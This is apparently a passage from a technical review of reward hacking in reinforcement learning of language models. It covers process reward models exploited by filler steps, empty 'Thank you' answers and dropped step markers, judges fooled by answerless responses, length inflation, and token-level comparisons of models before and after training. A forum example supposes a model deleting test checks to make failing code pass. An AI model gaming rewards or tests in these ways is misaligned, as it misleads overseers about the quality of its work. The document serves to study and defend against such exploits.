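| Reward | Greedy (%) | Sampled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Answer checker only | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Checker and summed PRM scores | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| Checker and Clip | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| Checker and Delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| Checker, Clip and Delta | 31.4 | 28.2 |

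Both remedies prevented the collapse, but the PRM then added little. Across six models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, combining Clip and Delta changed greedy accuracy on MATH by −0.4 to +0.9 points compared with the checker alone, and improved sampled accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

### Scoring by the worst step

PRMs are good at choosing among finished solutions but fail in training. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute this to a difference in how step scores are used. Developers who rank solutions usually go by the worst step, whereas reinforcement learning adds up the scores. Their method, PURE, uses the worst step in training too. Every step up to and including the worst one gets that step's score as its credit, and later steps get nothing.

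To do this without rewriting the training software, they change the step scores before the software adds them up:

$$r_k^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_k$$

The fraction is a weight that is largest for the lowest score. As $T$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the worst step. Cheng and colleagues use $T = 0.1$, which closely approximates this. In the filler example, adding the ten filler steps raises the total from 0.227 to 0.230.

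The rule also changes how much credit the mistake in step two gets. With summed scores, that step gets 0.5 without the filler and 10.0 with it, before any baseline. With the minimum, it gets 0.2 in both cases.

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on the human labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step* and used it to train three models on about 8,000 mathematics problems, using RLOO with eight responses to each problem. With summed scores, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was about 30%, compared with 39.5% for the untrained model. Adding an answer checker for a tenth of the problems didn't prevent this.

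With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. At about step 270, however, the PRM's scores rose sharply while the share of correct answers fell. Cheng and colleagues saw such hacking in every run that relied on the PRM alone. When they added the answer checker for a tenth of the problems, training remained stable and produced the best models. The table gives average accuracy on the five tests, in percent:

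| Model | Before training | Answer checker only | PRM only (minimum) | PRM and checker for a tenth of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |

These scores come from the best saved version of each model, so the PRM-only column doesn't show the damage from later hacking. The 53.3% depends heavily on one small test, AMC23, which has about 40 problems. The combined method scored 82.5% on it, and the other two methods scored 60%. On the remaining four tests, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged 46.0% with the combined method, 45.4% with the PRM alone and 45.3% with the checker alone. The combined method led by 2 to 3 points on the other two models, so the improvement is probably real but smaller than it appears from the 53.3% figure.

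### Three exploits and their causes

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which their policies exploited the PRM.

Summing the step scores taught the policy to plan and leave out the solution. In one response to a trigonometry problem, all seven steps describe what to do, such as combining constant terms, without doing it. In another response, which the researchers analyze in detail, three planning steps with high scores come before six solution steps, several of them wrong. Summing the scores made the planning steps more likely and the wrong steps less likely. Using the minimum score instead made all nine steps less likely, with the largest reduction at the first mistake.

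The process reward model's (PRM's) software treated a double line break as the end of a step. In some runs, the policy stopped writing double line breaks, which left the PRM with a single long step to score. This happened because Cheng and colleagues had tried subtracting a baseline, the average step reward of the other responses, once for every step, so a response with more steps had more subtracted from its total. For example, if a response's rewards add up to 0.4 and the baseline is 0.1, the result is 0.3 with one step, 0 with four steps, and −0.4 with eight. The researchers fixed this with a baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps.

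Rahman and colleagues found the same exploit with a reward that gives each correct step $1/K$ in a solution of $K$ steps. Here, too, the baseline favors fewer steps. If all steps are correct, the rewards add up to 1 whatever $K$ is, but their formula then subtracts an average reward $\mu$ at every step, which leaves $1 - K\mu$ before rescaling. Rahman and colleagues instead attribute the exploit to the division by $K$.

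Step markers can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the PRM. In *ExpRL* (2026), the headings that separate steps nearly vanished during training with process rewards and a length penalty. Most headings remained in a run without the penalty on a related model, so the paper attributes their disappearance mainly to the penalty.

In one exploit, the policy writes "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or an empty response instead of a solution. This was the most common exploit when the PRM was the only source of reward, and it caused the failure at step 270. A PRM processes text from left to right, so its score for a step can't reflect what comes next. "Thank you" can score well because it contains no mistake and could be followed by a full solution.

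Cheng and colleagues consider this exploit inevitable with current PRMs. That may be too pessimistic, since developers could mark where the response ends in the PRM's input and train the PRM on answers that stop too early. The answer checker is a simpler remedy, because an empty response never contains the right answer.

A checker can also miss bad responses. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores for Qwen2.5-7B while keeping the checker for a tenth of the problems. At step 361, some long and highly repetitive responses began to pass the check because their final answers were correct. Training collapsed four steps later. Treating repetitive responses as wrong didn't help much, because the policy switched to near-synonyms that the repetition detector missed.

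### High scores with almost no correct answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 AIME competition. The only reward came from a published PRM, with no answer checker. They did this with two PRMs, which failed in different ways.

The first PRM, from Skywork, estimates the chance of eventual success, so the researchers used its score at the last step. During training the score climbed from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%, which shows that the PRM gave high scores to solutions that were nearly all wrong. The low accuracy alone doesn't prove much, because these problems were probably too hard for such a small model under any reward. GPT-4o solved 9.3% of them, according to figures that Rahman and colleagues list.

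To find out what the policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to the 2025 problems while keeping the mathematics the same. The average score dropped from 0.641 to 0.472, so wording accounted for 43% of the gain over the original policy, whose solutions had scored 0.246. The comparison doesn't include rephrased solutions from the original policy, which would show how much any rewording lowers the score. The other 57% of the gain survived the rephrasing, but so few answers were correct that this doesn't show better reasoning.

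The second PRM, from Qwen, looks for mistakes, so the researchers scored each solution by its worst step. Within 100 training steps the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

This is the same exploit as PURE's "Thank you". Tiwari and colleagues attribute it to a PRM that penalizes errors without measuring progress, but the scoring rule also contributes. Under the minimum, another step can lower the score but never raise it, so a policy that can't solve the problem does best by stopping after one harmless sentence. In the first column of the filler table, stopping after the first step scores 0.9 under the minimum, while attempting the solution scores 0.2. Clip has this weakness too. Rules that give no reward for filler can therefore encourage a policy to stop without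 answering, unless something else in the reward requires an answer.

### Is filler a localized exploit?

Filler falls between the two categories. Each filler step is easy to identify, as in a localized exploit, but deleting one of the ten only lowers the sum from 10.9 to 9.95, and removing the whole gain requires deleting all ten. The gain comes from the number of steps, which is a property of the whole response.

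With summed scores and no baseline, credit is also highest at the start of the response, so someone using it to find the exploit would start at the wrong end. The first of the thirteen steps gets a credit of 10.9, the mistake after it gets 10.0, and the last filler step gets 0.95.

The change in the policy may be much smaller than the change in the text. After each step, the policy ends the response or begins another step. If the probability of ending is 50%, it writes an average of one more step, and if the probability is 5%, it writes an average of 19 more. A shift in this repeated choice could produce most of the filler, but none of these studies compared the token probabilities before and after training.

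Leaving out double line breaks is a highly localized exploit, because putting them back would restore the separate steps without changing a word. Rahman and colleagues found another localized exploit when they trained on the PRM's overall verdict. Their policy ended its answer with an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the PRM graded that problem instead. For two of their reward models, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the real problems fell to nearly zero. They stopped the exploit by requiring a single final answer with nothing after it. The wording that raised the Skywork PRM's scores is closer to a diffuse exploit, and no such simple rule would remove it.

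Detecting repetition requires comparing steps with one another. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques, with a process reward for resembling human critiques. Late in training, the model kept repeating the same critique, which raised the process reward while the outcome reward fell. Judging each critique separately would not have caught this, because every copy could be sound. The researchers instructed the judge to look for repeated arguments before scoring.

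## Which parts of a response raise its score

In several of the training runs with step scores, researchers learned what their evaluator rewarded only after a policy had exploited it. Testing the evaluator by itself beforehand can reveal some of this. The most direct test is to change part of a response and score it again. Deleting the compliment from the egg answer shows whether the score depends on it, and scoring the compliment alone shows whether it is enough to raise the score. These two tests can give different results. If an answer contains two compliments and either one is enough for the extra point, deleting one leaves the score unchanged.

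Edits like these work poorly for an exploit such as greater length, which isn't confined to one part of the response. Researchers instead compare many responses and estimate how much of the reward gain is associated with the change in length.

### Judges that accept responses with no answer

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested language models that grade answers to reasoning problems. These judges read the question, the correct answer and the response, then decide whether the response is right. This should be easy because they are given the correct answer.

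The researchers gave the judge ten very short responses with no answer in them. Some had no words, and the others were stock phrases that introduce a solution. Any "yes" from the judge is therefore a false positive. The table gives false-positive rates in percent over five sets of questions, three of them in mathematics. The last column is the highest rate for any one response on any one set.

| Judge | Average | Highest |
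|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a judge | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with extra negative examples | 0.1 | 2.9 |

All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

Zhao and colleagues discovered the weakness when one of their training runs, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the reference model rose sharply. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only the introductory phrases. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the ten empty responses 88% of the time on average, so a policy that solved fewer than 88% of the problems would score higher by giving an empty response. The policy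 that Tiwari and colleagues trained on a process reward model ended up behaving in much the same way.

For some judges, the particular tokens hardly matter, so this exploit is less localized than it appears. The Llama judges accepted responses without words about as often as they accepted the phrases. Neither contained a wrong answer for the judge to reject. GPT-4o was more sensitive to wording. On a set of questions from many subjects, it accepted the English phrases 22% to 29% of the time and the wordless responses less than 10% of the time.

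The judge's false-positive rate also depends on the rest of its input. When the researchers removed the question and left only the correct answer and the response, Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate on grade-school mathematics fell from 88% to zero. Perhaps the judge had been solving the problem itself and approving its own solution. On a set of open-ended reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%. Asking the judge to reason before deciding, and taking a majority vote of five verdicts, lowered the overall average false-positive rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 67% to 51% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 13% to 40%.

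Zhao and colleagues trained a more resistant judge by adding 20,000 examples to an existing dataset of 160,000 graded responses. To make each example, they sampled a question from the dataset, had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution, kept only the first sentence and labeled it wrong. None of these sentences matched the ten test responses. The resulting judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accepted almost none of the empty responses and agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did.

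In the last three Qwen2.5-7B rows, ordinary training as a judge cut the average false-positive rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The extra examples removed most of the rest and had a larger effect on the worst-case rate, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

These results come from rescoring a fixed list of responses, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new ones. Zhao and colleagues searched for text similar in meaning to the phrases they already had and found more that worked. They also suggest studying phrases from the end of a solution, such as remarks about having checked the work. Their extra examples don't cover these. Repeating the collapsed training run with the new judge would be a stronger test.

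### How much of an answer a reward model needs

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, shortened the answers in preference datasets instead of editing them. They cut off the end of both the chosen and the rejected answer, trained a reward model on what remained, and tested it on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on three datasets:

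| Part of each answer kept | Skywork | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.9 | 73.9 | 66.0 |
| First 50% | 75.9 | 73.3 | 72.2 |
| First 40% | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.7 |
| First 33% | 70.0 | 70.2 | 62.4 |
| First 25% | 69.9 | 63.6 | 55.6 |

Training on the first half of each answer matched or nearly matched training on full answers, and on RLHFlow it did better. Accuracy in some categories changed much more than the totals did. With 40% of each Skywork answer, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 81% to 70%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70% to 81%. The first half of each answer was also enough for DPO. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on full Skywork answers had a length-controlled win rate of 24.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.2% when trained on the first halves. Training on the first quarters gave 21.1%, slightly below the model's 21.5% before DPO.

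Even the first tenth of an answer can be informative. Qi and colleagues trained and tested separate reward models on four qualities in UltraFeedback, including honesty and helpfulness. Average accuracy was 88% with full answers and 70.5% with only the first tenth, compared with 50% for guessing.

In experiments by Qi and colleagues, early tokens were often enough to predict which answer people preferred. This supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that the signal separating good answers from bad ones is concentrated in those tokens. A good opening usually comes before a good continuation, so a reward model can learn from the opening even if annotators cared about what followed. In the paper's example, two answers to whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger both choose a number in the first sentence, so the rest adds little.

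The method also preserves relative differences in length. Cutting a 400-token answer and a 200-token answer in half leaves 200 and 100 tokens, so the first is still twice as long. A reward model that mostly prefers longer answers could do just as well on the shortened data. Keeping only the first 100 tokens of every answer would remove much of this difference.

Testing whether an exploit is in the opening requires swapping openings between answers while keeping the rest of each answer the same. If "What a thoughtful question!" raised the scores of both good and bad advice about eggs, the opening itself would be responsible for the increase.

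### Stray tokens in stories

A trained policy sometimes produces odd text that looks like a localized exploit, but nobody yet knows whether the evaluator rewards it. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short stories. In their comparison runs, a language-model judge scored each story against a fixed list of criteria. The training reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the original model did not improve consistently. Some stories contained stray non-English tokens. In one example, a meaningless string interrupts the opening sentence.

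The stray tokens may be reward hacking, as Motwani and colleagues describe them, but the example fits other explanations too. The string might raise the judge's score, or it might have no effect on it. In the second case, the string could be a side effect of training, which also made these stories more repetitive (the repetition score rose from 11.5 to 13.6) and reduced the randomness of the policy's word choices. Deleting the string and scoring the story again would help distinguish the two cases. If the score stayed the same, the string would not have raised the reward, and the judge would have failed to penalize a defect.

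The paper's own method compares stories in pairs and adds the criteria one at a time. It lowered the repetition score to 7.5 and kept the word choices nearly as varied as before training. This suggests that the fixed scoring contributed to the repetition, but it doesn't show how the stray tokens affected the judge's scores.

### Splitting a reward gain by length

Length is the best-documented diffuse exploit. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of PPO's reward gain comes from writing longer answers. They grouped answers from before and after training by length, in 20-token buckets, and compared the average reward within each bucket. If training improved the answers in ways unrelated to length, answers of the same length should score higher after training.

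Suppose there are 100 answers from before training and 100 from after:

| Length in tokens | Answers before | Answers after | Average reward before | Average reward after | Gain within bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–39 | 60 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 40–59 | 30 | 30 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 60–79 | 10 | 60 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 1.50 | 2.63 | – |

The overall reward rises by 1.13. To find the part unrelated to length, Singhal and colleagues average the gains within buckets, weighting each by its total number of answers:

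$$\frac{70 \times 0.1 + 60 \times 0.2 + 70 \times 0.1}{200} = 0.13$$

Better scores at the same length account for 0.13 of the gain, or 12%. The other 88% comes from answers moving into the longer length buckets, where scores were already higher.

The researchers applied this to 7-billion-parameter Llama models on the datasets WebGPT (questions that need long answers), RLCD (dialogue), and Stack (technical questions). They also repeated PPO with a KL penalty three times as strong.

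| Dataset | Average tokens, before and after | Reward gain | Gain at the same length | Share due to length | Share with stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 98% | 85% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 73% | 81% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 47% | 44% |

Singhal and colleagues summarize length's share of the score increase on WebGPT and RLCD as 70% to 90%, although their figure for standard PPO on WebGPT is above 90%. On Stack, answers were already close to the length limit before training, so they had less room to grow.

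The 98% figure is less reliable than it looks because answers on WebGPT more than doubled in length, so few length buckets contained answers from both before and after training. The stronger KL penalty kept the average at 120 tokens, which makes the comparison fairer. The gain was much smaller in that case, and length still accounted for 85% of it.

The calculation also attributes to length the effects of anything correlated with it. A longer answer may include a useful example or a step that a shorter one omits, and a reward model should score it higher for that. The share attributed to length is therefore an upper estimate of how much the policy gained from padding.

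A second experiment shows that the two are hard to separate. Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on how close an answer is to a target length. Language-model judges preferred the resulting answers to those from before training 56% of the time on WebGPT, 64% on RLCD and 59% on Stack, compared with 58%, 63% and 58% when the real reward model was used. On WebGPT, answers averaged 118 tokens with the length formula and 230 with the reward model.

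A preference for longer answers among the judges can't explain all of this. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the original model and picked the longest, the WebGPT answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. Training on length had therefore changed something besides length. The KL penalty may be the reason, since padding answers with repeated words would move the policy far from the reference model. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

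### From a small bias in the data to a large one in the reward model

The preference data that Singhal and colleagues used was modestly biased toward length, with the longer answer preferred in 56% of pairs on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. In the reward models trained on these pairs, the correlation between length and score was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. Most pairs were hard for the reward model to learn, and its confidence on them stayed near zero. It became confident mainly on pairs where the longer answer had won, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter answer had won.

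Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often helped on Stack, where the correlation between length and reward fell to −0.09. The trained policy wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and judges preferred them to answers from standard PPO 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

The relation between length and score is also nonlinear. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from length alone. The predicted score rose steadily with length for short answers, then leveled off, and in some cases fell slightly for very long ones. Subtracting a fixed amount per token would therefore undercorrect short answers or overcorrect long ones. The bucket method avoids this because it assumes no particular curve.

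### Length growth in newer models

Length is still a problem with newer models and group-based methods. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and a recent Skywork reward model. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, while the score rose from 77.2 to 90.6.

Their method, GR3, multiplies the reward $R$ by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer:

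$$\hat R = R \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the answer, $\bar\ell$ is the average length in its group, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 0.33$, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. Multiplying has an advantage over subtracting a penalty, because an answer with no reward gains nothing by being short. When Li and colleagues subtracted penalties instead, the policy quickly learned to write short answers and its performance suffered.

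| Qwen3-8B | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

GR3 scored higher with answers about as long as those from before training, so the improvement didn't require the extra thousand tokens. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, GRPO lowered the AlpacaEval score from 40.1 to 33.9, while GR3 raised it to 44.1.

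According to Li and colleagues, GR3 also kept the training reward that GRPO had gained. By contrast, Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that every attempt to restrain length during PPO lowered the reward. Apparently, a policy could score as well on the newer reward model without writing more, but ordinary GRPO didn't produce such a policy. This result calls for some caution because Li and colleagues passed the reward through a logistic function, which flattens differences among high scores. They also didn't split the gain by length, so it is unknown how much of GRPO's gain came from longer responses.

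### When the loss itself favors length

Answers can also grow longer although the evaluator has no preference for length. The original version of GRPO divides each response's contribution to the loss by its number of tokens. A response with advantage $A$ and length $\ell$ therefore gives each of its tokens a weight of $A/\ell$:

| Response | Advantage | Weight per token at 100 tokens | Weight per token at 1,000 tokens |
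|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1 | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.01 | −0.001 |

A long wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a short one does, and a short correct answer gets more reinforcement per token than a long one.

The effect of dividing by response length is clearest once the outcome is settled. Suppose the policy has made a fatal mistake and is equally likely to stop at 100 tokens or continue to 1,000. Both responses fail, with an advantage of −1. Without the division, the updates to this choice cancel on average, as they do at any token that doesn't affect the score. With it, stopping gets a penalty of 0.01 and continuing gets 0.001, so the average update favors continuing. After a correct solution, the same arithmetic favors stopping. Wrong answers therefore tend to get longer and correct ones shorter.

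Rescoring cannot reveal this bias, because the answer checker gives the short and the long failure the same score of zero. The remedy is to change the loss. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, which adds up the token terms without dividing by length. Motwani and colleagues used Dr. GRPO for their stories.

The GRPO objective that Li and colleagues give for their experiments doesn't divide by length either. If their software followed that objective, this bias can't explain why Qwen3-8B's answers doubled in length, and the likelier cause is the kind of answer the reward model scores highly.

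### Are hacking features isolated cues?

In *HARVE* (2026), Liu, Bo and colleagues argue that the features that fool a reward model form a structure with several dimensions, so looking for isolated cues is the wrong approach. They built 1,203 pairs of answers, each pairing a good answer with a "hacked" one that has a particular fault, such as invented authority or missing caveats. Eight reward models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of the test pairs. Length alone can't account for their errors, because the two answers are almost equally long in the legal and policy pairs, which make up about two-thirds of the set.

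The reward model's last layer computes the score as $r = w^\top h$, where $h$ is a list of numbers representing the response at its last token and $w$ holds the weights. For each kind of fault that a model handled badly, the researchers took the pairs in which the hacked answer had won and averaged the difference in $h$ between the hacked and the good answer. This gives one direction per fault. They then removed the part of $w$ that lies along these directions:

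$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

where $P$ projects onto the space that the directions span.

Suppose $w = (2, 1)$ and the second coordinate is the hacking direction. A good answer at $(1, 0)$ scores 2, and a hacked one at $(0.8, 1)$ scores 2.6. With $\alpha = 1$, the new weights are $(2, 0)$. The good answer still scores 2, but the hacked one drops to 1.6.

Averaged over the eight models, this edit raised the share of pairs in which the good answer scored higher from about 62% to 86% on the faults it targeted. Fine-tuning on the same examples raised it to about 70%. On the other faults, five models improved and three got slightly worse.

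For the claim about dimensions, Liu and colleagues split each direction into a part related to general style and a remainder. Removing only the style part lowered the share by 0.8 points on average, removing only the remainder raised it by 5.3, and removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. They conclude that hacking arises from interacting features that can't be reduced to separate cues.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The share measures only which answer wins, so two cues whose effects simply add up can look as though they interact. Suppose a hacked answer gains 1 point from style and 1 from false authority, and loses 0.8 for being worse, so it leads by 1.2. Removing either cue still leaves it ahead by 0.2, but removing both puts it behind by 0.8. The number of dimensions is also partly a result of the design, since the researchers chose three or four faults per model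 and calculated one direction for each.

The dimensions of $h$ also aren't positions in the text. By the last token, $h$ summarizes the whole response. One phrase, such as a reference to a court ruling that doesn't exist, could move it along several directions at once, while a slight change of tone in every sentence could move it along only one. *HARVE* therefore leaves open whether an exploit is localized or diffuse. It does show that a single edit to the reward model can counter several exploits without anyone having to find the tokens responsible. Whether a policy would then find new ones is unknown, because Liu and colleagues didn't train a policy with the edited models. (Activation monitors apply a related idea to the policy's internal states.)

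### What training is likely to find

Rescoring measures how much a change to a response affects the evaluator's score, but training can only reinforce what the policy writes. For example, if a meaningless string adds 5 points to any answer but the policy writes it once in a billion responses, a training run with about 31,000 prompts, like InstructGPT's, would almost certainly never produce it.

The KL penalty adds a second limit. Under the best possible policy, a bonus of $\Delta$ points multiplies the odds of a behavior by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 for a bonus of 1 point and $\beta = 0.1$. A compliment that the reference model writes once in a thousand answers would appear in 96% of answers, while a string that it writes once in a million would appear in only 2%.

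The policy could easily reach the empty responses that Zhao and colleagues' judge wrongly rewarded, because models often begin a solution with a stock phrase and the policy only had to stop after writing it. Longer answers are also easy to reach. Answers to the same prompt already vary in length, so if each extra sentence raises the score a little, the policy can lengthen its answers gradually without writing anything unusual. The meaningless string might raise the score far more per edit than added length does, but the policy would learn to write longer answers first.

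Deleting a sentence can also mislead, because the remaining text may refer to something that is no longer there, and the score may fall because of that incoherence. Rewriting the passage without the suspected feature, at about the same length, gives a cleaner comparison. Responses from the trained policy are the most useful to edit because they contain any exploits the policy learned. Even then, a drop in the score shows only that the evaluator rewards the feature. Finding out whether training made the feature more common requires comparing the policy with the model it started from.

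## Token-by-token comparison of models before and after training

A commenter on an online forum asked whether models that learn to cheat on coding tasks do so through large changes at a few tokens or small changes at most of them. Suppose a model writes that its program still fails the automatic tests, and that it should therefore delete the checks inside them. Training may have made every word of that plan slightly more likely, or it may have made one early choice much more likely and left most of the words alone.

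The commenter suspected that training changes the model's behavior greatly in certain situations, which trigger the hack, and hardly at all elsewhere. The original model may already know how to carry out each step of the hack, in which case training only has to teach it when to start. The commenter had no measurements, but researchers have since compared models token by token before and after training on mathematics.

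### Measuring the difference at each token

To compare two models, researchers feed both the same text and record the probabilities each gives to the next token at every position. *Jensen–Shannon divergence* turns the difference at one position into a single number. If $p$ and $q$ are the two models' probabilities and $m$ is their average, then

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m)$$

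The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when the two models assign identical next-token probabilities and about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) when they have no possible next token in common. Unlike ordinary KL divergence, it doesn't depend on which model comes first and can't become infinite.

Here are two positions in an answer to the egg question, with only two possible tokens at each:

| Position | Original model | Trained model | Divergence |
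|---|---|---|---|
| First word | "Six" 90%, "What" 10% | "Six" 30%, "What" 70% | 0.205 |
| Word after "Six" | "minutes" 98%, "or" 2% | "minutes" 97%, "or" 3% | 0.0005 |

For the first word, the average of the two models' probabilities is 60% "Six" and 40% "What". The KL divergence from this average is 0.226 for the original model and 0.184 for the trained model, with a mean of 0.205. The change at the first word is about 400 times as large as at the second.

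### Most positions barely change

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, applied this measure to Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. One trained version used DAPO, the variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and lets a token's probability rise further in each update. The other used SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe with tighter limits. The trained models wrote 32 solutions to each AIME 2024 problem, and the researchers compared the models at every token.

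The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions with DAPO and at more than 98% with SimpleRL. The pattern also held for other Qwen models, a Mistral model and a set of graduate-level science questions.

The average divergence was highest at the beginning of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly toward the end. Meng and colleagues link the early changes to the choice of approach and the late ones to formatting the answer and stopping. But individual responses varied a lot, and large changes could appear anywhere.

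Where the models differed, training mostly reordered tokens that were already plausible under the original model. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the DAPO model's top-ranked token was among the original model's top three more than 80% of the time. Only about 5% of these top-ranked tokens had a probability below 1% in the original model. The type of word was a poor predictor of where changes occurred. "The" was one of the most frequent tokens at positions with large changes, but most of its occurrences were at positions that hardly changed.

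The researchers usually calculated divergence using only the most likely tokens, as they did when sampling text. They kept tokens until their probabilities added up to at least 70%, then rescaled them. This hides some changes. If "minutes" fell from 98% to 75%, it would be the only token left in both models, so the divergence would be zero. The cutoff also exaggerates other changes. In the first row of the table, only "Six" would remain in one model and only "What" in the other, which raises the divergence from 0.205 to 0.69. But the changes were just as sparse when the researchers estimated the full probabilities, so the cutoff doesn't explain the main result.

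Not all training produces sparse changes. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-32B by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts, using 42,000 examples from a dataset built with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. This changed many more positions than reinforcement learning did, and divergence was higher throughout the response. Part of the difference may come from imitating another model's style, since in reinforcement learning the policy trains on its own text. The comparison still shows that the method can detect widespread changes.

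### Swapping tokens between the models

A large change in a token's probability may not affect the final answer. To test whether it does, Meng and colleagues combine the two models to generate each response, a method they call *cross-sampling*. In the forward version, the original model generates the response, but the trained model supplies the next token wherever the divergence between the two models exceeds a threshold. In the reverse version, the trained model generates the response, and the original model supplies the tokens at the positions where the two differ most.

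The table shows the average number of tokens these swaps had changed per response when accuracy reached the other model's level. It leaves out swaps in which both models chose the same token.

| Problems and training | Direction | Changed tokens | Share of response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Forward | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | above 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Reverse | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
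| AIME 2024, DAPO | Forward | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | above 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Reverse | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | below 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Forward | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | above 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Reverse | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | below 4% |

On AIME 2024, changing 38 tokens was enough to give the original model the full benefit of SimpleRL training, and 29 changes in the other direction removed that benefit.

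The researchers also stopped swapping after a set number of tokens and let the main model finish alone. Accuracy changed gradually as this number grew, and the first few swaps already had a measurable effect. The improvement was therefore spread over many decisions.

The forward results are stronger evidence than the reverse results, because an arbitrary disturbance is much less likely to triple the number of problems solved than to lower accuracy. Replacing tokens in a careful solution could lower accuracy just by disturbing it, and on AIME 2025 the reverse swaps took accuracy slightly below the original model's level.

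Still, the figure of 38 tokens understates how much the trained model contributed. It had to be run on everything the original model wrote to find the positions where the two disagreed. Those positions depended on the preceding text, so nobody could have listed them in advance. Many of the swaps replaced one reasonable word with another that a reader would consider equivalent, but such a swap can still change the rest of a solution because later tokens depend on it.

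### Tokens where the model is undecided

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so the sparse changes must have other causes. One is that updates cancel on average at tokens that don't affect the score. Another is that a policy that is nearly certain of the next token rarely samples any other. If the policy samples one of two tokens with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and the choice changes the expected score by $d$, the average update to the logit for this choice is $p(1-p)\,d$. This is $0.25\,d$ at even odds, but only about $0.001\,d$ at 99.9% certainty.

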